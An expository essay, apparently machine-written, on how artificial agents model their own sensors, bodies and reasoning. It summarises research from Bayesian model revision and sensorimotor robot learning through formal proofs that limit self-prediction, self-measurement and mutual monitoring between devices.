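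Comparing the predicted and actual number of rings would not expose the mistake, because the gang hypothesis predicts about six rings a month and the program gets about six. An agent can therefore predict its percepts very well and still misinterpret nearly all of them.

Adding wind to the hypothesis space would correct the program's conclusion, almost entirely because wind has a much higher prior. That prior is 500 times the gang's, so the program would favour wind by about 500 to 1. From the rings alone, the program would need more than a century of data to favour either explanation by a factor of three. It could settle the question in a day with other evidence, such as whether anything is missing from the house.

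One might instead give the program a catch-all hypothesis, "something else". But Bayes' rule requires a value for p(E|h), and nobody can say how probable six rings are when the cause is unspecified. If the program assigns a high value, it will attribute every surprise to "something else", and if it assigns a low one, it will again favor the gang hypothesis. A catch-all allows for the possibility that the agent is missing something, but the agent can't use it to predict what the alarm will do tomorrow.

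### Revising a model that no longer fits

Engineers face the same problem when a fault makes parts of a machine interact in ways the designer never intended. For example, liquid leaking from a pipe may corrode a nearby rotating part and increase its friction. The designer's diagram shows no connection between the pipe and the part, so a program limited to the interactions in the diagram can't find the true explanation.

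Sakhanenko, Rammohan and colleagues (2008) address such faults with a system called COSMOS, described in *A New Approach to Model-Based Diagnosis Using Probabilistic Logic*. They regard it as "unrealistic and computationally intractable" to put every way a machine might interact with its surroundings into one model, so COSMOS keeps a collection of smaller probabilistic models. Each model covers one stable situation or "context", such as normal running or a particular fault, and COSMOS switches models when it detects that the context has changed.

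If the data fit the current model poorly, COSMOS can also repair the model. It first proposes a change by abductive inference, reasoning from the evidence to a possible explanation. It then estimates the revised model's probabilities with the expectation–maximisation algorithm, which alternates between estimating the unobserved variables and adjusting the probabilities to match those estimates. In Piaget's terms, updating probabilities within a model resembles assimilation, while repairing the model resembles accommodation.

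The paper illustrates the approach with a motor-driven pump that draws liquid from a reservoir, sends it through a filter and returns it. One task is to detect a clogged filter before cavitation (the formation and collapse of bubbles in the liquid) starts. The program can't observe the clog directly, so it infers how clogged the filter is from pressure, flow and other readings. Its estimate also depends on earlier readings and on how clogged the filter was a moment before.

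Some of the evidence comes from what Sakhanenko and colleagues call "virtual sensors". A pipe may have no leak detector, but the program can calculate the ratio of inflow to outflow. If 100 litres enter and 90 leave, the pipe is probably leaking. But an outflow meter that reads 10% low would give the same ratio. To tell the two apart, the program would need a variable for the state of the meter as well as one for the pipe, just as the burglar alarm needed one for wind.

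Unlike the original alarm program, COSMOS responds to how well its own model fits. In the simplest case, though, that response is only a threshold and a switch, as in the thermostat with a warning light. Its models also describe the pump, which is not part of COSMOS. A robot that used COSMOS to model its own wheels and cameras would have a self-model, since each context would describe a way the robot interacts with its environment. That extension seems natural, but the pump example doesn't test it.

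### The cost of looking for a new model

An agent that discovers its model fits poorly still has to find a better one, and the number of candidates grows extremely fast with the number of variables. A Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by arrows, with no path of arrows leading back to its start. Three variables allow 25 different networks, five allow 29,281, and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. A computer that tested a million networks a second would need more than 130,000 years to try every network with ten variables.

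Virtual sensors can narrow the search. A single indicator could give general information about the whole pump, but it would need inputs from every component, which is too many to be practical. Sakhanenko and colleagues therefore divide the pump into small subsystems, each with its own indicators. If the leak indicator for one pipe changes, the program can start there. But the most troublesome faults cross between subsystems. An unusual vibration in a rotating part might lead the program to examine that part closely and overlook the leaking pipe beside it.

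Keeping old models also helps. If a pump has clogged before, COSMOS can reuse the model from last time instead of searching for a new one. Old models don't help in this way when the situation is new, which is when an agent most needs to notice that it has misunderstood something.

The variables available to a search limit what it can find. A program that already has variables for the pipe and the rotating part can propose a connection between them. A burglar-alarm program with variables only for burglars and rings could try every arrangement of the two without identifying wind as a cause. Someone would have to give it another sensor or concept, or it would have to invent a hidden variable and work out what that variable represented.

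Searching can also find a model that fits only by accident. For example, the alarm might follow a timetable that made it ring on exactly those six nights. This hypothesis gives the month's evidence a probability of 1, whereas wind gives it a probability of about 1 in 3.3 million. The timetable therefore has a much higher likelihood, but it is only one of about a billion possible timetables for 30 nights. If the program gives timetables in general the same prior as wind and divides it equally among them, wind ends up about 320 times as probable as the timetable.

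A program that constructs the timetable only after seeing the rings may not divide the prior. The safest remedy is probably to test a new model on evidence that wasn't used to construct it. The timetable predicts nothing about next month unless the program adds a rule for how it continues, and any rule it adds will probably predict wrongly within a few nights.

### Checking a learned interpreter

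Many learning systems use a neural network to go from evidence to a posterior in one step, instead of working through Bayes' rule for each percept. This is much faster, but engineers train the network on simulated examples, and it may give badly wrong answers when real evidence differs from them.

Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, correct such errors without needing to know the right answers. Their method uses a rearrangement of Bayes' rule:

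p(E) = p(E|h) p(h) / p(h|E)

The probability of the evidence doesn't depend on which hypothesis the agent considers, so the right-hand side must give the same number for every h. Suppose a network assigns burglary a probability of 50% after one ring of the original alarm. For burglary, the right-hand side is 0.00095 divided by 0.5, or 0.0019. For no burglary, it is 0.00999 divided by 0.5, or about 0.02. The two numbers differ, so the network has made a mistake, and the program can detect this without finding out whether anyone broke in.

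Mishra and colleagues train the network to reduce such disagreements on real data, in addition to the usual training on simulations. In their tests, this made the network's answers far more reliable on evidence unlike anything in the simulations. An agent trained like this can find errors in the step from percept to interpretation, the step that went unexamined in the wind hypothesis.

However, the test compares the network's answer with the agent's existing model, which may itself be wrong. A network that perfectly matched the original model of the alarm would pass the test, yet it would still give burglary a probability of 8.7% after every ring in a windy month.

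## Agents that learn their own sensors and bodies

The designers of the burglar-alarm program told it that one of its inputs was an alarm and that alarms respond to burglars. An agent could start with much less, knowing only that it receives one list of numbers and can send out another. Researchers have built several such agents to find out how much an agent can work out for itself about its own sensing and acting.

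### A robot with unlabelled sensors

Pierce and Kuipers (1997), in *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors*, imagined a creature that emerges into an unknown environment without knowing what its sensors sense or what its motors do. They modelled it as a learning program controlling a simulated robot in a room six metres by four. At each step the program received 29 numbers and could send two, without being told what any of them meant. Twenty-four of the numbers it received were distances to the nearest object in different directions, although one of these sensors was broken and always gave 0.2. Another was the battery's voltage, and the other four made up a compass. The two numbers it sent set the speeds of the robot's right and left treads.

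The program first moved at random for five minutes and compared every pair of sensors on two measures: how far apart their readings were on average, and how much they differed in the share of time they spent at each value. Two sensors counted as similar if, on both measures, the gap between them was less than twice the gap between either one and its own closest match. The program then joined similar pairs into chains. A sensor facing forward has little in common with one facing backward, but a chain of similar neighbours connects them. This produced one group containing all 23 working distance sensors and nothing else.

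The program found the layout of the group by placing sensors with similar readings close together. Two dimensions were enough to fit most of the data, and the positions formed a ring with a gap where the broken sensor should have been. But the program put each of the four compass readings in a separate group, although an engineer would call them one instrument.

The program then used the ring to study its motors. When the robot turns, the edge of a wall passes from one sensor to the next, so the program could measure motion around the ring. It tried 32 combinations of tread speeds for 20 minutes, averaged the motion each produced, and used principal component analysis to reduce the averages to a few basic patterns. The strongest pattern was turning, which the robot could produce by running its treads in opposite directions. The next was moving forward, with both treads running the same way.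 This gave the program one control for each motion. Pierce and Kuipers got the same two controls for a robot whose motors set turning and forward motion directly, so what the program learned depended on what the motors did rather than on how engineers had wired them.

These results give the program a modest self-model, since it can predict how its readings will shift when it turns. They also depend on the strong assumptions that nothing else in the room moved, the sensors had no noise, and neighbouring sensors gave similar readings. Real sonar can violate the last assumption, because sound may glance off a smooth wall and never return. Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues later wrote in *Learning from Uninterpreted Experience in the SSH* that the 1997 work had solved "a very restricted version" of the problem. In Luger's terms, the assumptions are the program's schema.

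### Finding the dimension of space

In 2003, Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal asked whether an agent could also discover something about the space around its body. Their method, published as *Is there something out there?*, develops an idea of the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who thought that people get their notion of space from the changes they can cancel by moving. If a cup slides a metre away from someone, it looks smaller, but she can restore the original view by walking a metre forward. If the cup fades in the sun, she can't restore its colour by moving.

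The method counts these changes in four steps:

1. The agent holds its motor command constant while the environment changes, and discards any inputs that stay the same. These come from sensors that register only its own body, such as the angle of a joint.
2. The agent moves while the environment stays still. It counts the independent ways in which the remaining inputs vary, and calls this number m.
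3. The environment changes while the agent stays still, which gives a second number, e.
4. Both change at once, which gives a third number, b.

The number of independent changes that the agent can cancel is then

d = m + e − b

The formula works because any change that both the agent and the environment can produce is counted in both m and e, but only once in b. Suppose an agent can slide along a rail, and a lamp on the same rail can slide and change colour. The agent's movements alter only how bright the lamp looks, so m is 1. The lamp can alter its apparent brightness and its colour, so e is 2. Together they can alter only brightness and colour, so b is also 2. This makes d equal to 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, which is the number of dimensions of the rail. Colour is left out of d because only the lamp can change it, so it adds one to both e and b.

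In ordinary space, d should be 6, because a rigid object can move in three directions and turn about three axes. In a space of n dimensions, d should be n(n + 1)/2, which is 3 on a flat surface and 10 in four dimensions. The first organism simulated in 2003 had two eyes on a jointed arm and three lights to look at, and its d was 6.

Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues repeated the exercise in *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, using the head of a virtual rat with eyes, ears and whiskers. They scrambled its signals so that the algorithm received 300 inputs and controlled 300 outputs, none of which corresponded to a single sensor or muscle. The algorithm again found six cancellable changes. It also found motor commands that produced these changes. Those commands moved the whole head rigidly, whereas random commands moved the head, eyes and eyelids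 in unrelated directions.

A third simulation, in *A Non-linear Approach to Space Dimension Perception by a Naive Agent* (Laflaquière, Argentieri and colleagues, 2018), gave a different number. It used a head that could turn but not move from its place, surrounded by three lights that moved on a sphere.

| Simulation | Agent moves (m) | Environment moves (e) | Both move (b) | Cancellable changes (d) |
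| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two eyes on an arm, three lights | 12 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Virtual rat, nine light sources | 14 | 27 | 35 | 6 |
| Head that can only turn, three lights | 9 | 6 | 12 | 3 |

The turning head was in three-dimensional space like the others, but it could cancel only rotations. An agent that wandered freely over a flat surface would also get 3, so an agent cannot tell from the number alone which kind of world it is in. It could find out by reversing the order of two movements. On a flat surface, a step north and then a step east leads to the same place as the same steps in reverse order, but two turns of the head about different axes usually leave it facing a different way when their order is reversed. Philipona and colleagues had begun experiments on this kind of test.

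The agent may also count changes that aren't spatial. If a lamp gets brighter, an agent that controls its own pupils can cancel the change by narrowing them. One of the 2003 organisms could do this, which should raise its d to 7, but it couldn't tell from the total alone that the seventh change differs from the other six.

The counts are also hard to get right. A sample run in the Neurorobotics Project's *Source code for sensorimotor_dependencies.organisms*, a later reimplementation, gives 10, 5 and 11 for the simplest organism, so d is only 4. Philipona and colleagues said that their original estimation method needed unrealistic accuracy. In tests by Laflaquière and colleagues, a similar linear method worked well when no movement exceeded a millionth of a degree, but got steadily worse as the movements grew. A method designed for curved data never found the correct m or b. Laflaquière and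 colleagues traced this failure to data that stretched much further in some directions than in others, and proposed that the agent change its movements to spread the data more evenly.

The second step also assumes that the agent can tell when the environment is still. An agent can tell when it is holding its own command constant, but it can't directly tell whether the environment is still. In the simulations, the researchers kept the environment still. An agent on its own could repeat a movement and check whether it got the same inputs each time, but this check would fail if something in the environment happened to move in step with the agent.

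### Robots that model their own bodies

An agent can use the same reasoning to learn about its own shape. Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues (2018) simulated an arm with a retina at its tip and more joints than it needed, so that many settings of the joints put the retina in the same place. In a rich enough environment, two settings always give the same view only if the retina is in the same position. By treating such settings as equivalent, the agent recovered the retina's possible positions on a plane and the directions it could face.

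Work on physical robots has usually given the agent more to start with. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that started with information about its parts but not about how they fitted together. It moved its joints, recorded how its body tilted, and generated simulated bodies that would have tilted in the same way. Next it made the movement for which the simulations' predictions differed most. After 16 movements it used its best model to plan a way of walking. In 30 trials, it found the correct arrangement of its parts 13 times, compared with 8 for a version that chose its movements at random. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model and found a different way to walk.

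Lipson's group later used cameras instead of a list of parts. In 2022, Boyuan Chen and colleagues put a robot arm in front of five cameras and trained a neural network on the recordings. Given the angles of the joints and a point in space, the network predicts whether the arm occupies that point. Its predictions were accurate to about 1% of the arm's workspace. In 2025, Yuhang Hu, Jiong Lin and Lipson showed that a robot could learn a simulation of itself from short videos. The robot planned movements in the simulation before making them, detected when its body no longer matched the simulation, and recovered from damage by relearning it. In January 2026, the group described a robot face that watched itself in a mirror to learn how its motors changed its expression, and then learned to move its lips in time with speech.

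These are self-models in the full sense, but they cover only the robot's body and leave out how the robot interprets its sensor data. If someone knocks the camera, a robot that can revise only its model of its arm will conclude that the arm has bent. The burglar alarm that could not consider wind as a cause had the same limitation.

### Interactions without built-in meanings

Olivier Georgeon's agents start with even less than Pierce and Kuipers's program, because they don't receive separate lists of inputs and outputs. Their basic units are interactions, each combining an attempt with its result, such as "move forward and succeed" or "move forward and bump". The agent sees these interactions only as arbitrary labels, such as A and B. In *Designing Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Georgeon and Sakellariou call an agent "environment-agnostic" if its decision-making contains no knowledge of the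 environment.

Each interaction also has a fixed number, its "proclivity", which makes the agent tend to seek or avoid it. The agent chooses an interaction, and a separate layer of software carries out the attempt and returns the interaction that actually took place. The agent might intend B (moving forward) and get E (bumping into a wall). By recording sequences, the agent learns which interactions tend to follow which. If B has a proclivity of −1 and C has one of 5, and B usually makes C possible, the agent learns to accept B to get C, because the two add up to 4.

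In one experiment, the agent could try to move forward, turn left or right, or touch what was in front of it or on either side. The environment returned a single bit, whose meaning depended on which action the agent had tried. Guillermin and Georgeon (2022), in *Artificial Interactionism*, use this feature to criticise the standard textbook picture, in which an agent receives a percept from the world and then decides what to do. In their design, the input is the outcome of something the agent tried. Such an agent may learn to touch the space ahead before moving, using one interaction to find out what another would do.

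The contrast with the textbook picture may be smaller than they suggest, because an ordinary agent can also keep a record of what it did before each percept. The agents differ more in what they learn. A sensorimotor contingency is a relation between an action and its sensory consequences. *Sensorimotor Contingencies* (2025) distinguishes between contingencies that follow at once from physical laws and those that result from an action unfolding over time. Philipona's method uses immediate consequences, whereas Georgeon's agents learn sequences of any length. Georgeon's agents could learn that a corridor ends in a wall without representing walls, corridors or two-dimensional space.

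Designers still decide what these agents seek. Georgeon and Sakellariou note that an agent given a positive value for turning would learn to spin in place. "No built-in meaning" therefore describes the agent's knowledge but not its preferences.

### Is it worth knowing a structure?

All these agents learn relations among signals. Pierce and Kuipers's program has no information that its sensors measure distance. It couldn't distinguish its robot from a mirror-image robot in a mirror-image room, because every signal would be the same. *Space as an invention of biological organisms* draws the stronger conclusion that an agent can acquire the notion of space without any real physical space, as long as there are changes it can cancel. The virtual rat shows how this could happen, since its world was a set of equations in a computer.

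An old objection in philosophy suggests that such knowledge is worth very little. In 1927 Bertrand Russell argued that people know the structure of the physical world but not the intrinsic character of the things in it. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that knowing only that *some* relation with a given structure exists is almost trivial. For example, there is a relation that arranges any four people in a ring, because we can list them in some order and pair each person with the next, and the last with the first. Knowing that such a relation exists tells us only that there are four of them. Russell admitted in a letter to Newman that his claim, as he had stated it, was either false or trivial.

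Newman's objection would apply to Pierce and Kuipers's program if the program knew only that some relation arranges 23 things in a ring. Even counting mirror images as the same, 23 sensors could form about 560 billion billion rings, and some relation corresponds to each of them. But the program also knows which sensors give similar readings as it wanders, and in what order an edge will pass across them when the program sends a particular command. Nearly all the other rings would give the wrong order, and the program could find this out by turning.

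The agent's own actions therefore identify the relation, which Newman's argument leaves open. They also help the agent tell whether it turned left or the room rotated to the right, which someone watching only a recording of its sensors couldn't do. If the agent knows it sent no command, it can conclude that the change came from outside, provided its motors move only when it commands them to.

This reply only partly refutes Newman. It shows that the agent has substantial knowledge of how its inputs depend on its outputs. But the agent still knows nothing about what lies beyond the signals except that something there produces this dependence, which could be a room or a program that simulates one. That is a serious limitation for an agent that wants to know what the world is made of. It matters less for epistemological access, because how an agent's inputs depend on its outputs is a large part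 of how it perceives. This dependence doesn't include what the agent infers from its inputs, which none of these methods examines.

### Having something at stake

Pierce and Kuipers's program found that its battery reading hardly changed, so it classed the reading as constant and of no use for steering. This was reasonable for prediction, but an animal that dismissed hunger in the same way wouldn't live long. The program's method had no way to identify the battery reading as more important than the others. In a sense the reading didn't matter, since nothing bad would happen to the program if the battery ran out.

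Enactivists think this is why such programs have no viewpoint of their own. In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) argue that a correlation between a system's states and the world isn't enough to make those states mean anything to the system. The system must also be autonomous and adaptive. An autonomous system consists of processes that depend on one another to keep going. An adaptive system adjusts how it interacts with its environment to avoid situations that would destroy it. A bacterium is both, because it continually rebuilds itself and swims towards chemicals it can use and away from harmful ones. Its surroundings can therefore be better or worse for it, regardless of any observer.

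Engineers have found it hard to build machines that produce and maintain themselves in this way, so some researchers aim for self-sustaining habits of movement instead of a metabolism. Kiverstein and colleagues suggest modelling such habits with the free energy principle, which describes organisms as acting to remain in the states expected of them. They accept that the same mathematics can describe a swinging pendulum as inferring the state of another pendulum. To exclude such cases, they look for systems that can actively change their relation to their environment. They also discuss critics who doubt that the mathematics can capture an organism's history or the asymmetry between an agent and its surroundings.

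Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015), in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, reject the claim that a system needs a living body to have a viewpoint. They point out that bacteria follow rules just as programs do, so if following rules ruled out a viewpoint, bacteria would have none either. On their account, a system needs to see itself as having goals. Their program starts with no notion of a goal. It observes its own actions, such as moving blocks, and learns to describe itself as trying to reach certain arrangements. It also learns what each action requires and achieves, and can then explain an earlier move as preparation for a later one. They call the result "cold" first-person meaning because it is information without feeling.

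This program comes closer to epistemological access than Pierce and Kuipers's does, because it interprets its own behaviour. But Botelho and colleagues allow a system to attribute to itself goals that don't influence what it does, so the program could explain its past actions neatly and still be wrong about why it performed them.

Whether an agent needs something at stake depends on what we want to explain. Suppose two robots have identical models of their sensors and bodies, but only one has to find its own electricity. They will predict their own readings equally well, so by a predictive test they have the same epistemological access. An enactivist can still say that only the robot that could run out of power has any reason to care whether its predictions are right, though even that robot may fall short of a bacterium, which also has to rebuild itself. The difference could affect how much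 the robots learn later, because the one that has to recharge itself will find out if it misreads its battery, while the other could go on misreading it indefinitely.

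## Proofs that self-models are incomplete

None of the robots that learned about their own bodies had a complete model of themselves, and an informal argument suggests that no agent could. A complete model has to include everything in the agent. The model is in the agent, so it has to include a model of itself, which has to include another, and so on forever. *Modeling observers as physical systems representing the world from within* (2017) compares this to a painter, Alice, who wants to paint the whole universe but cannot paint herself, because her picture would have to show her at the easel with the picture on it.

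This argument proves too much, because the same reasoning implies that a cell could never copy itself. The cell would have to contain a complete copy, which would have to contain another, and so on. Cells avoid this problem by using their DNA as instructions for building proteins and also copying it letter by letter, without carrying out the instructions.

### How a program can contain its own description

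Programmers run into the regress when they try to write a program that prints its own text. A program that prints "hello" is longer than the word it prints, and a program that prints *that* program is longer still. Adding another print command each time leads to an infinite regress, as *Embodied observations from an intrinsic perspective can entail quantum dynamics* (2020) points out. The way out is to use one piece of text twice, as in this instruction:

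> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys the instruction writes out all of it, including the quotation. The words inside the quotation marks describe those outside, which give the steps for producing the quotation, so the instruction doesn't have to contain a complete copy of itself.

Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 makes this general. Suppose we number all possible programs, and let f be any computable rule that turns one program number into another. The theorem guarantees that for at least one number n, program n and program f(n) do exactly the same thing. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, uses it to obtain a program that describes itself:

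1. Let f(y) be the number of a program that ignores its input and prints y. Such a program is easy to write for any y, so f is computable.
2. By Kleene's theorem, some program n does the same thing as program f(n). Program f(n) prints n, so program n also prints n, which is its own number.

Anyone who knows the numbering can recover the program's full text from n. A program can also count the instructions in its own description or search them for a known bug. So the regress doesn't prevent an agent from having a complete description of itself.

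But a self-model has to predict, and a description may not be enough for that. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every program and input, whether that program will ever stop. Svozil concludes that even a system with a complete theory of itself can't predict everything it will do. Kleene's theorem lets a program contain its own description without an infinite regress, but the regress returns if the program is written to predict its own answer by running that description step by step. The simulated program starts simulating itself, as does the program inside that one, and none of them ever reaches an answer.

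Kurt Gödel described a similar limit for formal languages. A language rich enough for arithmetic can describe its own grammar. But in a passage that Svozil quotes, Gödel said that "a complete epistemological description" of a language can't be given in that same language, because the language can't define which of its own sentences are true.

### A question with no right answer

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) proved that every device, however fast, faces some question it cannot be sure of answering correctly. For example, suppose a machine lights a green lamp for yes and a red lamp for no. The table shows what happens when someone asks it which lamp it is about to light.

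| Question | If it lights green (yes) | If it lights red (no) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will you light the green lamp? | Correct | Correct |
| Will you light the red lamp? | Wrong | Wrong |

The machine can't get the first question wrong or the second one right. Wolpert's definitions extend this to any device that observes, predicts or remembers. Let u be a complete history of the universe. A device is a pair of functions of u:

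- X(u) is its setup, meaning how someone has configured it, including the question it has to answer.
- Y(u) is its answer, which is 1 for yes and −1 for no.

A device "weakly infers" a quantity Γ if someone can set it up to correctly answer any question of the form "Does Γ equal γ?" More exactly, for every possible value γ there must be a setup x such that, in every history u where X(u) = x, the answer Y(u) is 1 if Γ(u) = γ and −1 if not.

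Now let Γ be −Y, the opposite of the device's own answer. One of the questions about Γ is then "Does −Y equal 1?", which amounts to "Will you answer no?" To be sure of answering it correctly, the device would need a setup that guarantees Y = −Y, which is impossible because Y is either 1 or −1. So no device can infer the opposite of its own answer. It can't infer its own answer either, because "Will you answer no?" is also one of the questions about Y.

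The proof doesn't depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or the speed of light, and it would apply even to a machine that could solve the halting problem. Time plays no part in it either, so it covers memories of the past as well as predictions. Wolpert concludes that, in a limited sense, Laplace was wrong to think that someone who knew enough about the present could predict the whole future without error.

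The result is also narrow. Wolpert shows that for any single quantity, some possible device can infer it, so a second machine could learn which lamp the first will light. The first machine could do this itself if it had a printer, by printing "I am about to light the red lamp" and then lighting it. But the printed slip would then be its answer, and it would fail on the question "Will the slip say no?" An agent can therefore predict any one of its outputs by using another, but it can't use an output to answer every question about that same output.

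An answer can affect what it describes and still be correct. Suppose a program has 1,000 bytes of free memory and has to report how much will be free after it stores the report. If storing a number always takes 8 bytes, the program should report 992. This answer is a fixed point, meaning it is still true after the program gives it. The question about the red lamp has no fixed point, because giving either answer makes that answer false.

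Svozil uses the same idea to argue that self-inspection has limits if measuring a thing always changes it. He accepts that in classical physics the disturbance could in principle be made arbitrarily small, for example by using a very light pendulum to measure a very heavy one. In quantum mechanics, it can't be smaller than the exchange of a single quantum. But as the memory example shows, an agent can still report correctly if it can predict the disturbance and allow for it.

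### Two devices that try to predict each other

Many engineers would give an agent a separate monitor to watch the part that makes decisions. Wolpert proved that if the two devices are "distinguishable", one can monitor the other, but they cannot both monitor each other. Two devices are distinguishable if any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other.

The proof is by contradiction. If the monitor can infer the decision-maker's answer, it has a setup that guarantees the two answers match. If the decision-maker can infer the monitor's answer, it has a setup that guarantees the two answers differ, since it must be able to answer correctly whether the monitor's answer is no. Because the devices are distinguishable, someone could choose both setups at once. The answers would then have to both match and differ, which is impossible.

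Devices that aren't distinguishable can weakly infer each other, because the two conflicting setups may never occur together. Wolpert also defines "strong inference", which is closer to one computer emulating another. To strongly infer a second device, the first must be able to bring about any setup of the second and correctly answer questions about what the second then concludes. No two devices can strongly infer each other, even if they aren't distinguishable.

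If an agent's monitor can infer its decision-maker, and the two can be set up independently, the decision-maker can't also infer the monitor. To check the monitor, a designer would need a third device, and the same problem would arise for that one.

### An observer inside the system it observes

Wolpert's proof concerns a question about an agent's own answer, whereas Breuer (1995) proved in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* that an observer can't distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it. This applies to classical and quantum systems, whether they evolve deterministically or stochastically.

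A robot whose memory consists of three switches is in a room with one lamp. The memory has 8 states and the lamp has 2, so together they have 16. The robot can tell two of these combined states apart only if they leave its memory in different states, so it can distinguish at most 8 of the 16. Waiting doesn't help, because the memory will still have only 8 states in which to record the 16 earlier ones.

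Counting explains the classical result for finite systems, and *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) gives the same explanation, that the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole. Breuer's argument doesn't depend on counting. *Rovelli's relational quantum mechanics, monism and quantum becoming* (2013) sets out its two requirements. Consistency requires that if the observer's state indicates that the whole is in a certain state, that state of the whole includes the observer's actual state. "Proper inclusion" requires, roughly, that the whole can vary in more ways than the observer. Two different states of the whole can then include the same state of the observer, so the observer can't tell which of the two the whole is in.

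If one of the switches followed the lamp and the connection never failed, the robot would always know whether the lamp was on. Half of the 16 states would never occur, and the robot could distinguish the rest. But if the connection can fail, the same memory state fits both "the lamp is on and the sensor works" and "the lamp is off and the sensor is stuck", as with the thermostat that had only one thermometer.

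Critics have used a similar point to argue that the theorem is less significant than it sounds. According to *Assessing Relational Quantum Mechanics* (2021), it shows only that nobody can work out the state of the whole from the measuring apparatus alone, and it isn't clear why anyone would expect to. Even an apparatus with enough capacity to record everything else couldn't show that its records were correlated with what they were supposed to record. The paper calls the theorem's central requirement "highly contentious" and its practical consequences unclear.

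Much of this criticism is about physics. The physicist Carlo Rovelli used the theorem to support his claim that "there is no meaning in being correlated with oneself", which helps him explain why quantum measurements have definite results. *Assessing Relational Quantum Mechanics* replies that parts of an observer are correlated with each other, since her left hand is never more than two metres from her right. The paper also says it is unclear how a limit on what she can know would change what physically happens.

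In the classical case, the two states that the robot can't distinguish are identical in its memory and differ only in the room, so they show a gap in its knowledge of the world rather than of itself. To get a result about self-knowledge, we have to treat one part of an agent as the observer and the whole agent as the system. For example, if a robot stores its self-model in a tenth of its memory, some different states of the remaining memory will correspond to the same self-model. This limit doesn't determine *which* differences the self-model must leave out, so a designer could choose to leave out the unimportant ones.

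The quantum version adds a different limit. Two systems can be entangled, which means that describing each one separately leaves out correlations between them. Breuer showed that an observer can't measure such correlations between itself and an outside system, though a second observer outside both could.

Aerts argues in *Undecidable classical properties of observers* that an observer can't perfectly observe its own perfection. An observer is "perfect" with respect to a property if it gives the right answer whatever state the observed thing is in. If an observer correctly reported that it was not perfect at observing its own perfection, that report would itself be a perfect observation, so it should have reported the opposite. A second observer could check the first, but would then need checking too.

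This standard is much stricter than the ones people use in practice. Aerts accepts that real observers can be right about many properties with high probability. The doctor who counted her X-rays didn't need to assess her own judgement perfectly to learn that she diagnosed pneumonia too often.

### Knowing what one is about to do

An agent usually wants to predict its environment so that it can act on the prediction. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who studies the theory of agents, has based a definition of knowledge on this idea, and that definition leads to another limit on self-knowledge.

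In Garrabrant's definition, a policy specifies what an agent does in each possible environment. The agent knows a fact if it can make its choice of policy depend on that fact in any way it likes. For example, suppose Maya can take an umbrella every day or leave it at home every day. If she knows whether it is raining, she can also take it only when it rains, or only when it doesn't. If she has no idea whether it is raining, she can't follow either of these last two policies.

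Now suppose the fact is Maya's own action. If she knew it in this sense, she could follow the policy "leave the umbrella if I take it, and take it if I leave it". But she can't follow that policy in any possible environment. So she can't know her own action, provided she could have done at least two different things.

The proof depends on defining knowledge as the freedom to act on a fact in any way, which is not how people usually use the word. Someone who has promised to drive her sister to the airport may be sure that she will, and most of us would say she knows it. Under Garrabrant's definition, she knows it only if she could use that knowledge to stay at home. The definition also implies that an agent with only one possible action trivially knows every fact, because it has no policies to combine. Garrabrant finds this odd and admits to being confused about what it means to say an agent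 "could" follow a policy.

Still, the argument is right that an agent can't both predict its next action infallibly and be free to do the opposite of whatever it predicts. This matters for an agent that uses a self-model to correct itself. Suppose the doctor predicts that she will prescribe antibiotics as soon as she hears a crackle, and so orders an X-ray instead. The prediction was useful because it led her to act differently, which also made it false.

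The agent can avoid this conflict by accepting weaker self-knowledge. She may learn what she did only after she has done it, and use past decisions to guide later ones. Or she may rely on a forecast of her behaviour that is usually right, though it will stay reliable only if she seldom uses it to do the opposite of what it predicts.

### Whether a supervising part can complete the model

*Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (Fields, Glazebrook and Levin, 2024) argues that no number of added layers can fill all these gaps and give a robot a complete representation of itself. For example, if a robot can't model how it interprets its camera, an engineer might add a supervisor that watches the camera software. On this argument, the robot's representation of itself would still be incomplete.

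The proofs begin with a finite universe divided into a system and its environment. The two must be separable, meaning they aren't entangled and each has its own state. All information passing between them crosses a boundary that can carry only a fixed number of bits at a time.

To extract meaning from those bits, the system needs a standard of comparison, as someone measuring a table needs a metre stick. Physicists call a physical standard of this kind a quantum reference frame. In a robot, the frame for recognising doors would include whatever machinery interprets a pattern from the camera as a door ahead.

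The proof starts from the fact that a frame needs more machinery than the bits it reads. It follows, according to Fields and colleagues, that:

1. A frame can't read enough bits to count its own parts, so it can't determine its own size or its complete behaviour, meaning what it would output for every input.
2. Another frame in the same system can't determine these either, because it doesn't have access to all the bits that the first one reads.
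3. A supervisor is separated from the part it supervises by a boundary like the one between system and environment. It therefore has to treat that part as something external.

Adding a second supervisor only adds more frames that no part of the system can fully determine. Fields and colleagues also infer that a supervisor can't deliberately change another part's frame into one it has chosen. Any physical system's model will leave something out, so the system can receive inputs it can't predict. If prediction became perfect, they argue, the system and its environment would be entangled and would no longer count as two separate things.

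They conclude that a system can represent itself only by rough rules of thumb, and that it generally can't check its self-model against observations. They explicitly apply this to artificial neural networks. A component added to report on a network's processing would not have full access to the computations it explained, so they expect networks to make up explanations of themselves, as people often do.

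Fields and colleagues treat an agent's model of itself as one component's model of another, subject to the same limits as a model of the environment. This part of their work supports Luger's similar view that an agent has to know itself by the same indirect means as it knows a chair, though their argument comes from physics.

### How much the physical argument establishes

Fields and colleagues hold that disputing the limits they describe means disputing basic assumptions of current physics. These assumptions are fairly mild. Any robot is finite, and its boundary is clear enough for most purposes, although whether two systems count as entangled depends on how someone describes them. The quantum formalism isn't essential, because they note that the classical case follows from Edward Moore's 1956 theorem about identifying a machine from its inputs and outputs.

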